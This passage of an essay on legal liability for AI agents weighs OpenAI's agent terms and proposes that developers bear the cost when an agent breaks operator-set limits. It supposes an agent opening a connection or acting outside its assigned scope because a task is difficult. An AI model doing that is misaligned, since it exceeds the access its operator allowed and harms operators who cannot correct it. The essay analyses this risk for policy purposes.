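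OpenAI's rules for agents resemble the customer's side of this arrangement, since the customer chooses the agent's access, sets its limits and supervises its work. Holding the customer responsible is reasonable when a manager gives a careless order or an operator grants far more access than a task needs.

Holding the operator responsible works less well when the model chooses the harmful act. Unlike a cloud server, an agent might decide to open a connection because its task is difficult. The operator can't correct this tendency and may not even know that the model has changed. In its 2025 agreement, OpenAI promises notice of an update only if it materially reduces what the service can do. A new version that finished more tasks but went outside its assigned scope more often might not require notice.

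A better division would make the developer responsible if an agent breaks clear limits that the operator set in the documented way. The operator would remain responsible for giving the agent unnecessary access and for ignoring warnings. If both contributed, they would share the cost, as in the $10 million example without an indemnity. Developers would probably charge more for this, but they are better placed than a retailer to measure and reduce the risk.

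Applying this rule would need both the operator's logs and the developer's training records, so a contract could require each side to preserve its records and share them after an incident. A large bank may be able to negotiate such terms, but a small retailer usually accepts OpenAI's standard agreement by clicking "I agree".
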